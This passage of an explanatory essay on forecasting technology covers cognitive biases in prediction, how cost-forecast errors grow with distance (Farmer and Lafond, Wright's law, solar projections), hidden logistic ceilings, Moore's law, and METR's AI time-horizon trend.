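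- **Best guess:** 33.9 days on average
- **If everything went as badly as possible:** 48.6 days
- **Actual time:** 55.5 days

In one study, the average thesis took longer to finish than the average worst-case forecast. In another, students named dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project. Only 13% finished by the first date, 19% by the second and 45% by the third. The dates were too early, and the students were far too sure of even the latest ones.

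Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people predicting when they will finish a task focus on their plan and neglect their past experience. They also explain away earlier delays. For example, they might blame a late essay on a broken computer and see it as irrelevant to when they will finish the next one. Forecasting a case from its own details is called taking the inside view, while the outside view starts from how similar cases turned out.

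The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects have taken and ignoring whatever seems special about the current one. This is good advice for building another bridge or moving another office, but it is harder to apply to a new technology because people can disagree about which earlier cases are similar.

The planning fallacy applies to people's own tasks. Buehler and colleagues found that people did not underestimate how long others would take, and later work suggests that observers tend to overestimate it. Moore and Healy note that people also often overestimate how long their own tasks will take when those tasks are short.

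In technology, the planning fallacy matters most when the people building something announce when it will be ready. The James Webb Space Telescope, for example, launched 14 years later than originally planned. The fallacy gives little reason to push back every forecast about a whole field, which many groups are working on and nobody has planned. If the finding about observers carries over, outsiders may even underestimate the pace of progress. But predicting when a classmate will finish an essay is very different from predicting an industry's progress.

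### Detailed scenarios

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often break this rule, and named the error the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, people read a description of a woman called Linda that suited a political activist. Between 80% and 90% ranked it as more likely that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. The added detail makes the statement fit the description better, and people judge its probability by the fit.

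Critics reply that people may be misunderstanding the question rather than committing a fallacy. They could take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean "plausible". Kahneman and one of these critics, Ralph Hertwig, ran a joint study of the wording, with a third psychologist as arbiter (described in Chandrashekar et al., 2021). People make the error less often when asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description.

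The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* discusses a version that avoids the first objection and is closer to forecasting. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. A separate group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities. Each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the first to mean "suspension without an invasion". The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the whole story easier to believe.

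Forecasts of technology often come as stories with several steps. Suppose someone predicts that by 2035 most homes in a country will have a robot that does the laundry. The story needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| Robot hands become cheap | 80% |
| Software copes with unfamiliar homes | 64% |
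| Regulators approve the robots | 51% |
| Factories make enough of them | 41% |
| Most households buy one | 33% |

If a forecast depends on five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened, it has only about a 33% chance of coming true (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). People who find each step likely may think the whole forecast is about as likely as a single step.

However, the calculation gives the chance of only this route, and other routes may lead to the same result. If a second, independent route also had a 33% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 55%. Splitting a forecast into more steps and leaving each at 80% can also make any forecast look unlikely. With ten steps, the chance falls to 11%. The same calculation applies to forecasts of little change. A prediction that progress in AI will stall because investors lose patience and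 chip supplies tighten also requires several things to happen.

Scenario writers can reply that they are offering one illustrative path and do not claim that every detail will come true. A detailed path can expose gaps in an argument, and people can check it later. The AI Futures Project filled its scenario AI 2027 with concrete predictions for this reason, and scored the first year's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

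There are good reasons to write scenarios, but readers may believe them too readily. The futurist Jane McGonigal, who encourages people to imagine the future in detail, accepts that vividly imagining an event makes people think it more likely. Writers can reduce the problem by stating how likely they think the whole sequence of events is, or by publishing a second scenario that ends differently.

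### Familiarity mistaken for understanding

People also think they understand how things work better than they do. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. After learning to use a seven-point scale, participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again along the way, and their ratings fell after they tried to explain how the items worked.

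The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, such as the names of capital cities, or procedures, such as cooking pasta. This suggests that the task did not just make people more modest overall. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and experts.

One explanation is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works and wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio works. Another explanation is that people mistake information they could easily look up for knowledge they already have. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that answers from AI could make this worse, especially when a shallow explanation seems deep.

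Someone who uses a chatbot every day may therefore feel able to predict what the next one will do, despite having little idea of what causes the models to improve or fail. This is plausible, but the experiments measured how well people thought they understood existing objects and involved no forecasting. It is also unclear which way the illusion would bias a forecast, since a frequent user could be too sure that a fault will soon disappear or that it never will.

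The remedy is to write out how each step in a forecast would cause the next. Although detailed stories can distort people's judgement, a causal explanation has to say how better software would lead to robots that fold laundry, which a story can leave out. Related research on political opinions suggests that asking people to explain how a policy would work can make them less sure of it, while asking them to list reasons for their view can make them more extreme.

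### Who gains from a confident forecast

A forecaster may express more confidence than they feel. *The social implications of planning* (Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone, 2006) reports an experiment in which people predicted how long a task would take them, either aloud to an experimenter they knew or anonymously. Those who answered aloud underestimated the time, as people usually do, but those who answered anonymously did not. The spoken predictions also tracked the actual times less closely. This suggests that some of the planning fallacy comes from wanting to make a good impression, although one experiment can't establish how much.

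The founder of a technology company has stronger reasons to sound sure. Promising an early date attracts investors, staff and customers long before anyone can check it. Whatley and Agar (2025) give the example of Elon Musk's missions to Mars, whose target date moved from 2022 to 2024, then 2026, then 2028. They argue that such promises succeed because of a "horizon bias", a cultural tendency to think the results of new technology are closer than they are, much as people on a long march assume they have almost arrived once they can see their destination. They say the bias is strongest when someone lays out a clear series of steps from the present to the goal.

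Whatley and Agar support this with well-chosen cases, including half a century of promises to cure cancer. But they don't count how many forecasts came too early and how many too late, and a repeatedly broken promise is easier to remember than an advance that nobody predicted. The planning fallacy gives their claim some support when people forecast their own projects. The claim is much weaker as a general rule about technology, and recent AI forecasts count against it because they have mostly underestimated the pace of progress.

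Critics and journalists also have incentives to favour certainty, whether the forecast is optimistic or pessimistic. A critic known for calling a technology a fad has a reputation to protect, just as a founder does, and a definite prediction makes a better headline than a range from 2028 to 2060.

Inside companies, incentives can push forecasts up or down. *Human judgment* lists seven ways this happens. Salespeople may forecast high to ensure the factory produces enough, or low to beat their targets easily and earn a bonus. Others raise a forecast because their managers react badly to low ones, or withhold information that would change it.

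A forecaster's incentives are a reason to give their stated confidence less weight, but not evidence that the forecast is wrong. A founder who profits from predicting an early date may still be right. A record of past forecasts would be more informative, but people who sell predictions don't always keep one. Whatley and Agar cite a consultancy's 2022 report that predicted synthetic biology would make ageing treatable but gave no date. When someone asked about the firm's earlier publications, a spokesperson said it no longer kept its past reports.

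## How forecast error grows with distance

Researchers can use hindcasting to build a track record for a forecasting method without waiting for the future. They take an old series of prices, hide everything after a chosen year, apply the method to the rest and compare its forecasts with the hidden prices. Repeating this for many cutoff years and products shows how large the errors usually are and how fast they grow as forecasts reach further ahead.

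Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used past data to test forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies. They also derived a formula for the expected error that uses only the length of the past record, the forecast distance and a measure of how erratic costs have been. Someone extending a cost trend can use this formula to calculate a range, which people are bad at guessing.

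### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Let *y* be the natural logarithm of a technology's unit cost. In Farmer and Lafond's model, *y* changes every year by a constant drift *μ* plus a random shock *n*:

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + *n*

Small changes in the logarithm of cost are roughly percentage changes, so a drift of −0.10 means that costs fall by about 10% a year on average. The volatility *K* is the standard deviation of the shocks. For solar modules between 1980 and 2013, the drift was −0.10 and the volatility was 0.15. With those values, prices in the model rise in about one year in four, even though the trend is downwards.

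The more common method is to fit a straight line through the logarithms of past costs, which assumes that one year's deviation from the line has no effect on later years. Suppose a component costs $100 and its price has been falling by 10% a year, so both methods predict $90 for next year. If a factory fire raises the price to $120 instead, the line predicts about $81 for the year after, or slightly more once it is refitted. Farmer and Lafond's model starts from the latest price and predicts $108.

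When a technology's price rises above its trend line, the best starting point for a forecast depends on the cause. The trend line is the better guide if the cause is temporary, such as a factory closure lasting a few months, but the latest price is better if the cause is permanent, such as a new safety rule. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest price gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future. Most of their data series were too short to test directly whether prices return to the trend line or continue from their latest level.

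Whether shocks fade or last also affects how sure a forecaster should be. If they fade and the forecaster knows the trend line exactly, a forecast for twenty years ahead is as accurate as one for next year. If they last, they accumulate, and the error grows with distance even when the forecaster knows the average rate of change exactly.

### The error formula

In practice nobody knows the drift, so the forecaster estimates it as the average yearly change in the past. With *m* yearly changes on record, this is the total change divided by *m*. To forecast *t* years ahead, the forecaster adds *t* times the estimated drift to the latest value of *y*. The forecast error is then:

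error = *t* × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next *t* shocks

The shocks are independent and each has variance *K*², so the sum of *t* of them has variance *tK*². The estimated drift is an average of *m* changes, each with variance *K*², so its variance is *K*²/*m*. Multiplying the drift error by *t* multiplies its variance by *t*², giving *t*²*K*²/*m*. The drift error comes from past shocks, which are independent of future ones, so the two variances add up to *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

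The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility from the same *m* changes, and a short record can make a technology look calmer than it is. Allowing for this brings in one more factor, and the expected squared error, in units of the estimated yearly volatility, becomes:

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

When the forecast distance *t* equals the length of the record *m*, the term *t*²/*m* equals *t*, so not knowing the slope contributes as much error as all future shocks together. Beyond that distance, uncertainty about the slope is the larger source of error. The typical error on the logarithmic scale grows roughly with the square root of the distance at first, and later roughly in proportion to the distance.

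The table applies the formula to a hypothetical device that costs $100 today, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. The central estimate of its cost in ten years is $37 in both cases.

| | 33 yearly changes on record | 5 yearly changes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of future shocks, *t* | 10 | 10 |
| Contribution of the slope, *t*²/*m* | 3 | 20 |
| Expected squared error, with the extra factor | 13.9 | 60 |
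| Typical error in *y* (square root × 0.15) | 0.56 | 1.16 |
| 95% range in *y*, either way | 1.10 | 2.28 |
| The same range as a factor | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Cost in ten years | $12 to $111 | $4 to $360 |

Both forecasters have seen the same average decline and the same volatility, but one has a long record and the other has only five yearly changes. Their ranges for next year's cost hardly differ, extending a factor of 1.4 either way for the long record and 1.6 for the short one. For the cost in twenty years, the factors are 5.7 and 64. At that distance, the forecaster with the long record can still be fairly confident that the device will get cheaper, while the other has to allow for a cost more than three times today's.

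### Testing the formula

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The other 53 included transistors, DNA sequencing, solar modules, televisions, beer and many industrial chemicals. For every year with enough earlier data, they used the five most recent yearly changes in cost to forecast the cost in each later year on record. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

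The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice the predicted size throughout, because real shocks are not independent. Years of unusually fast improvement tend to follow one another, as do slow years, so the accumulated shocks are larger.

Farmer and Lafond therefore assume that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. They chose a carry-over of 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors well at almost every distance. The average they measured directly in the cost series was only about 0.25, which predicts errors that are too small. They note that the series are too short to measure the carry-over reliably, and they leave open whether the model is correctly specified. The larger value is probably the better one to use in the formula, since it reproduces the errors forecasters would have made. For the invented device with 33 yearly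 changes on record, it widens the ten-year range from a factor of 3 to about 4.4.

The forecasts up to 11 years ahead did not significantly overestimate or underestimate the pace of progress. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few technologies had records long enough to check this.

Errors also fell when Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record behind each forecast from 4 yearly changes to 16, by roughly the amount expected if each technology's drift stays the same. With METR's two doubling times, a forecaster has to choose between extending the whole record and extending only its recent part. For unit costs, the whole record has usually been the better guide. It is uncertain whether that also holds for AI time horizons, because their growth rate may have changed.

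Faster-improving technologies were also more volatile. A straight line relating volatility to improvement rate explained 87% of the variation between technologies:

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

Costs that fell faster also tended to fluctuate more. The cost of milk had a drift and a volatility of about 2% a year each. Transistor costs fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.50 a year with a volatility of 0.24, and DNA sequencing costs fell at 0.84 with a volatility of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern in advance. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

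The pattern makes the future cost of a fast-improving technology hard to forecast, even when a large drop is almost certain. Suppose two technologies each have 33 yearly changes on record and the volatility that the line gives them. If one improves at a rate of 0.05 a year, the plain formula's 95% range for ten years ahead is 1.1 to 2.5 times cheaper. If the other improves at 0.50 a year, its range is 8 to about 2,800 times cheaper.

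### Wright's law

A forecast that depends only on the date leaves out whatever makes costs fall. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed that the cost of making something falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In early studies, the figure was about 20%. At that rate, a product that costs $100 after the first 1,000 units should cost $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and $51 after 8,000.

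If the factory makes 1,000 units every year, these doublings take one year, then two, then four, and the cost falls more and more slowly. If production grows by a steady percentage, the doublings come at regular intervals and the cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Wright's law then gives the same forecast as a simple trend over time, which researchers in this field call Moore's law even for technologies other than computer chips.

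*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compares Wright's law with the time trend on 51 technologies, using a version of the law in which shocks accumulate, as they do in Farmer and Lafond's model. The Wright forecasts used the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have, but were still only slightly more accurate than the time-trend forecasts.

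They explain this by noting that cumulative production usually grows at a nearly constant rate, because adding each year's output to everything made before smooths out yearly jumps. For solar modules, it grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year, and each 1% increase in cumulative production went with a 0.38% fall in price. Multiplying the two gives a decline of 0.121 a year, the same as the time trend. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had earlier tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) and ranked Wright's first, though Farmer and Lafond describe Wright's and Moore's laws as roughly tied.

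The two laws give different forecasts when someone can decide how much to produce. If producing more lowers costs, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying a lot of it early, and a forecast based only on time won't include that effect. But falling costs can also increase production, because cheaper products sell better. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between production and costs is well established, but not which one causes the other.

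### Solar power as a test case

Solar power costs have a long record, and many organisations have forecast them. Farmer and Lafond put the 2013 price of a solar module at $0.82 per watt. Their model gave about a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030. The figures they used imply a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.13. Lafond and colleagues got almost the same forecast from Wright's law by assuming that cumulative production would keep growing at its past rate.

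The large models that inform climate policy gave very different results. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, while the actual rate was 15%. Over a decade these differences compound:

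| Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|
| 2.6%, the average projection | 77 |
| 6%, faster than every projection | 54 |
| 10%, roughly the long-run rate for solar power | 35 |
| 15%, the actual fall | 20 |

The modelling teams knew about the trend, since many of their models include Wright's law. But the models also limit how fast solar power can spread and set "floor costs" below which its price can never fall. Way and colleagues found no empirical evidence for such floors, and real prices have repeatedly fallen below them. Each limit may have looked prudent, but they all damped the trend and so pushed the projections in the same direction. The 2,905 projections therefore gave far less information than the same number of independent projections would have.

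The modellers call these figures projections, meaning the consequences of a scenario, and do not offer them as forecasts. Way and colleagues say that the same models do better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels. Solar power is a favourable case for trend extrapolation, because its cost kept falling. Even so, the cost fell faster in that decade than its long-run trend, so a forecaster who extended the trend would also have underestimated the fall, though by much less.

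Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past expert forecasts of 2019 energy costs with forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws, which extrapolate past trends. The laws' central forecasts were closer to the real costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often. For 2030, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the laws did, so they appear to have been too confident in their forecasts and to have expected costs to fall too slowly.

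All the methods underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies compared. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which a method that assumes a constant drift cannot anticipate. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, one of the researchers cautions that the study covers one period and technologies whose costs move together. Because all six technologies benefited from the same policies, their results are closer to one independent observation than to six. Experts can also overestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

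*Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, concludes that long-term projections still overestimate the costs of solar power, wind power and batteries. The review covers 40 studies and 150 long-term scenarios, according to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025). The same article reports that lithium-ion storage prices had fallen to about $175 per kilowatt-hour by 2020, when the most optimistic projections were still around $250. Most projections for 2050 lie between $60 and $360, and some recent bids are already at or below $60. Bids for individual projects can be well below the average price, so they don't show that the whole market has fallen that far.

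PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the lifetime cost of solar electricity rose by 1% in 2025, although the cost of installing a solar plant fell by 6%. Electricity costs also depend on interest rates and on how much each plant generates. The model predicts that module prices will rise in about a quarter of years, so one flat year is weak evidence that the trend has ended.

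Part of the recent fall in installation costs came from a price war among Chinese manufacturers. Such competition can push prices down faster than the cost of making a panel, and prices may recover when it eases. Lafond and colleagues estimated that solar module prices fall by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, a percentage known as the learning rate. TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* describes an industry roadmap that now puts the rate at 26%. The two estimates use different methods, and a price war would raise the roadmap's figure without any improvement in technology.

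### Technologies missing from the tests

Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full cost history to exclude the 13 that had not improved significantly. A forecaster partway through that history would not have known which ones to exclude. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose costs rose at a logarithmic rate of 0.13 a year. Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, citing coal and carbon dioxide capture as examples. The tests support extending a well-established decline in costs, but they provide much less evidence about whether a new technology will have one.

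Technologies that survived are also overrepresented in the data. A product that its makers abandoned after three years leaves no cost record worth publishing, and researchers are more likely to publish a cost curve that falls smoothly. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data, taken from such publications, probably have a strong sample bias. Farmer and Lafond's results held when they repeated their test on random halves of the data, but this check could not reveal a bias that all 53 technologies share.

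The sample is narrow, since 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of many chemicals' raw materials. Long series also produce many more forecasts than short ones, so US milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts. But Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference.

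Almost all the series record unit costs or prices, which leave out changes in quality. A television that costs the same as its predecessor but has a much better picture counts as no progress. The tests do not cover the dates of inventions, the scores of AI systems or METR's time horizon. The arithmetic of drift and accumulated shocks can be applied to any measure that grows exponentially, but the 0.63 carry-over and the link between speed and volatility may not hold for those measures.

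Cost forecasts leave out adoption, among other things. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) tested adoption forecasts on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead and with a technology at only 5% of its eventual spread, though every technology in the sample did become established. For solar electricity in 2050, their central forecast is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range of 18 to 290. Despite this sixteenfold range, they conclude that even the most aggressive official scenarios for solar power are too low.

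The error formula also assumes that the model has the right form. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the electrolysers that make hydrogen from water, compared several defensible versions of Wright's law. In one version, for instance, each country learns from its own production, while in another all countries learn from one another. The versions gave materially different projections even with the same learning rate. A forecaster who isn't sure which version applies therefore needs a wider range than a single version gives.

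New technologies are the hardest to forecast, because the formula needs at least four yearly changes and gives very wide ranges when it has only a few more. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* recommends asking experts how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site, which they can judge more reliably than future costs. Researchers then take the outside view by looking up how fast costs fell for older technologies with similar ratings. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind turbines and solar plants that concentrate sunlight, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. However, all three technologies succeeded, and a wide enough range would pass this check easily.

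## When a trend bends, speeds up or breaks

Farmer and Lafond's error formula allows for variation from year to year, but it assumes that a technology's average rate of improvement stays the same. That rate can fall as a technology nears a limit or rise when someone finds a better method, and at first either change may be smaller than the errors in the data. Moore's law went through several such changes over half a century. METR's time horizon has a much shorter record, and people who study it disagree about whether its growth is steady or accelerating.

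### How a ceiling stays hidden

In the logistic equation, the growth of a quantity *N* depends on how close it is to a ceiling *K*:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

The bracket is the share of the ceiling not yet reached, so early growth is almost exponential, at the rate *r*. If *E* is the pure exponential that the curve follows at the start, the solution is:

*N* = *E*/(1 + *E*/*K*), which rearranges to (*E* − *N*)/*E* = *N*/*K*

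In the second equation, the proportional shortfall from the exponential (left side) always equals the share of the ceiling already reached (right side). The growth rate falls by the same proportion. The table applies this to a technology that initially doubles every four months.

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Time until half the ceiling |
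|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8.0 months | 0 |

When a technology reaches 10% of its ceiling, its doubling time has lengthened by only about two weeks, which most forecasters would attribute to noise. But it will reach half the ceiling after another 3.2 of the early doubling times (log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2), and its growth rate will have halved by then.

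Three exact, evenly spaced measurements are enough to calculate the ceiling, but small errors ruin the calculation. Suppose the true ceiling is 100 and the true values are 2.44, 4.76 and 9.09. A forecaster measures the first two correctly and gets the third slightly wrong.

| Error in the third measurement | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 5% too low | 31 |
| 1% too low | 69 |
| none | 100 |
| 1% too high | 179 |
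| 5% too high | no ceiling |

In the last row, growth appears to speed up, so no logistic curve fits. More measurements would help, because their errors partly cancel, but the forecaster would still have to infer the ceiling from a very slight bend.

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis studied the size of these errors in 1994 by fitting logistic curves to thousands of simulated series. As a rule of thumb, they found that the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one nine times out of ten if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point has an error of no more than 10%. The estimates get much worse when the data cover less of the curve. The slowdown is already plain by the halfway point, so the method becomes dependable only when it is too late to predict the bend. The simulated data also came from logistic curves, whereas a technology may follow some other shape.

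### Moore's law and successive S-curves

Kurzweil's series of S-curves adds up to steady exponential growth only under certain conditions. Suppose each new technology has ten times the ceiling of the last and reaches its midpoint ten years later. The sum of their S-curves then grows tenfold every decade, with small ripples, as long as new technologies keep arriving on schedule. If one is late, the total levels off until it arrives. If each raises the ceiling by a smaller factor than the last, the total falls below the exponential trend, even though each technology still follows its own S-curve.

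A new technology starts as a negligible part of the total and ends up as nearly all of it, so it has to grow faster than the total for a while. Anyone who extrapolates from its first few years will therefore overshoot the long-run trend.

Computer chips are the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. He expected this to continue for ten years, taking the number from about 64 to 65,000. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Over ten years, that change reduces the growth from 1,024-fold to 32-fold. The often-quoted doubling time of 18 months came from David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel, and referred to chip performance.

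Moore revised his forecast because one of three sources of past growth was running out. He had split that growth into larger chips, finer lines and cleverer layouts that wasted less space. By 1975 there was little wasted space left, which a graph of total growth would not have shown.

The other sources lasted because engineers kept replacing the methods behind them, each of which had its own limit. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. They went from mercury lamps to ultraviolet lasers and then, around 2019, to extreme ultraviolet light. The trend continued partly because the industry planned for it. From the 1990s until 2016, chipmakers published a shared roadmap of what the next generations of chips would require, so that suppliers could have lenses, chemicals and machines ready in time. Forecasters who extrapolated Moore's law in those years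 were partly extrapolating a plan that companies were spending billions to carry out.

Keeping to the plan took more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density kept growing exponentially because research effort rose fast enough to offset the decline in what each researcher contributed.

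Different measures of chip progress slowed at different times. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also needed less voltage, so chipmakers could run them faster without overheating the chip. Then voltage stopped falling as quickly, and clock speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles per second. Transistor counts kept rising, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that the company's doubling time had lengthened from two years to about two and a half. A forecaster in 2004 who expected clock speeds to keep rising along with transistor counts would have been fairly accurate about the counts but badly wrong about the speeds.

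### How METR measures the time horizon

No physical quantity plays the part of transistor counts in AI, so METR has to construct one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where there is no reliable time, METR uses an estimate.
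2. An AI model attempts each task six times, with tools, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's results that gives its chance of success for each task length. This curve is also logistic, but it describes how success falls as tasks get longer, not how a technology grows over time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR plots it against the model's release date.

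The curve in the third step has the form:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* the task length, *α* the model's general ability and *β* how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*.

The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

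A stricter standard gives a much shorter horizon. GPT-5's horizon at an 80% success rate was only 25 minutes, according to the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR reports very similar growth trends for the two standards, so the choice between them affects how capable a model seems more than how fast models seem to be improving.

### From seven months to under four

METR's original trend, covering models released between 2019 and 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time depends on the period and tasks measured.

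| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is a weak test of the new tasks, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the second row, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so have a slightly different trend.

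METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. That doubling time is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days in the table, but this isn't evidence of a slowdown because the tasks are different. The time horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

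The faster trend applies to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in real work inside AI companies, models can handle only much shorter tasks than the benchmark trend implies.

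### Steady, accelerating or levelling off

A drop in the doubling time could be a single step or part of a continuing acceleration. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings fit into 40 months. The table compares this with steady doubling and with a logistic curve whose ceiling is 100 times today's value. All three start at 1 with a doubling time of about four months.

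| Months from now | Levelling off at 100 | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 8 | 10.5 |
| 24 | 39 | 64 | 415 |
| 36 | 84 | 512 | 3.8 million |

Nobody could tell these curves apart after six months with measurements as noisy as METR's, but after two years the highest forecast is more than ten times the lowest.

METR has preferred a plain exponential. When it introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because fitting only the early part of such a curve can give wildly different ceilings. These are good reasons not to forecast a particular ceiling, but they don't rule one out. The March 2025 comparison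 also came before most of the fast recent growth.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is a more demanding test. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures and checked how well each predicted results over the following six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. The measures were METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics scores, an unusual machine-learning benchmark named WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

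Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. On the other three measures, two separate trends fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. For the time horizon, both trends are exponential, so an exponential can fit each period well and still give bad forecasts across the break between them.

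Epoch AI found that several continuously accelerating curves performed almost as well, so the test can't show whether the growth rate rose once or is still rising. In WeirdML, the exception, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. The acceleration may be concentrated in the kinds of task they have targeted. However, there was only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, so the test could have missed a change.

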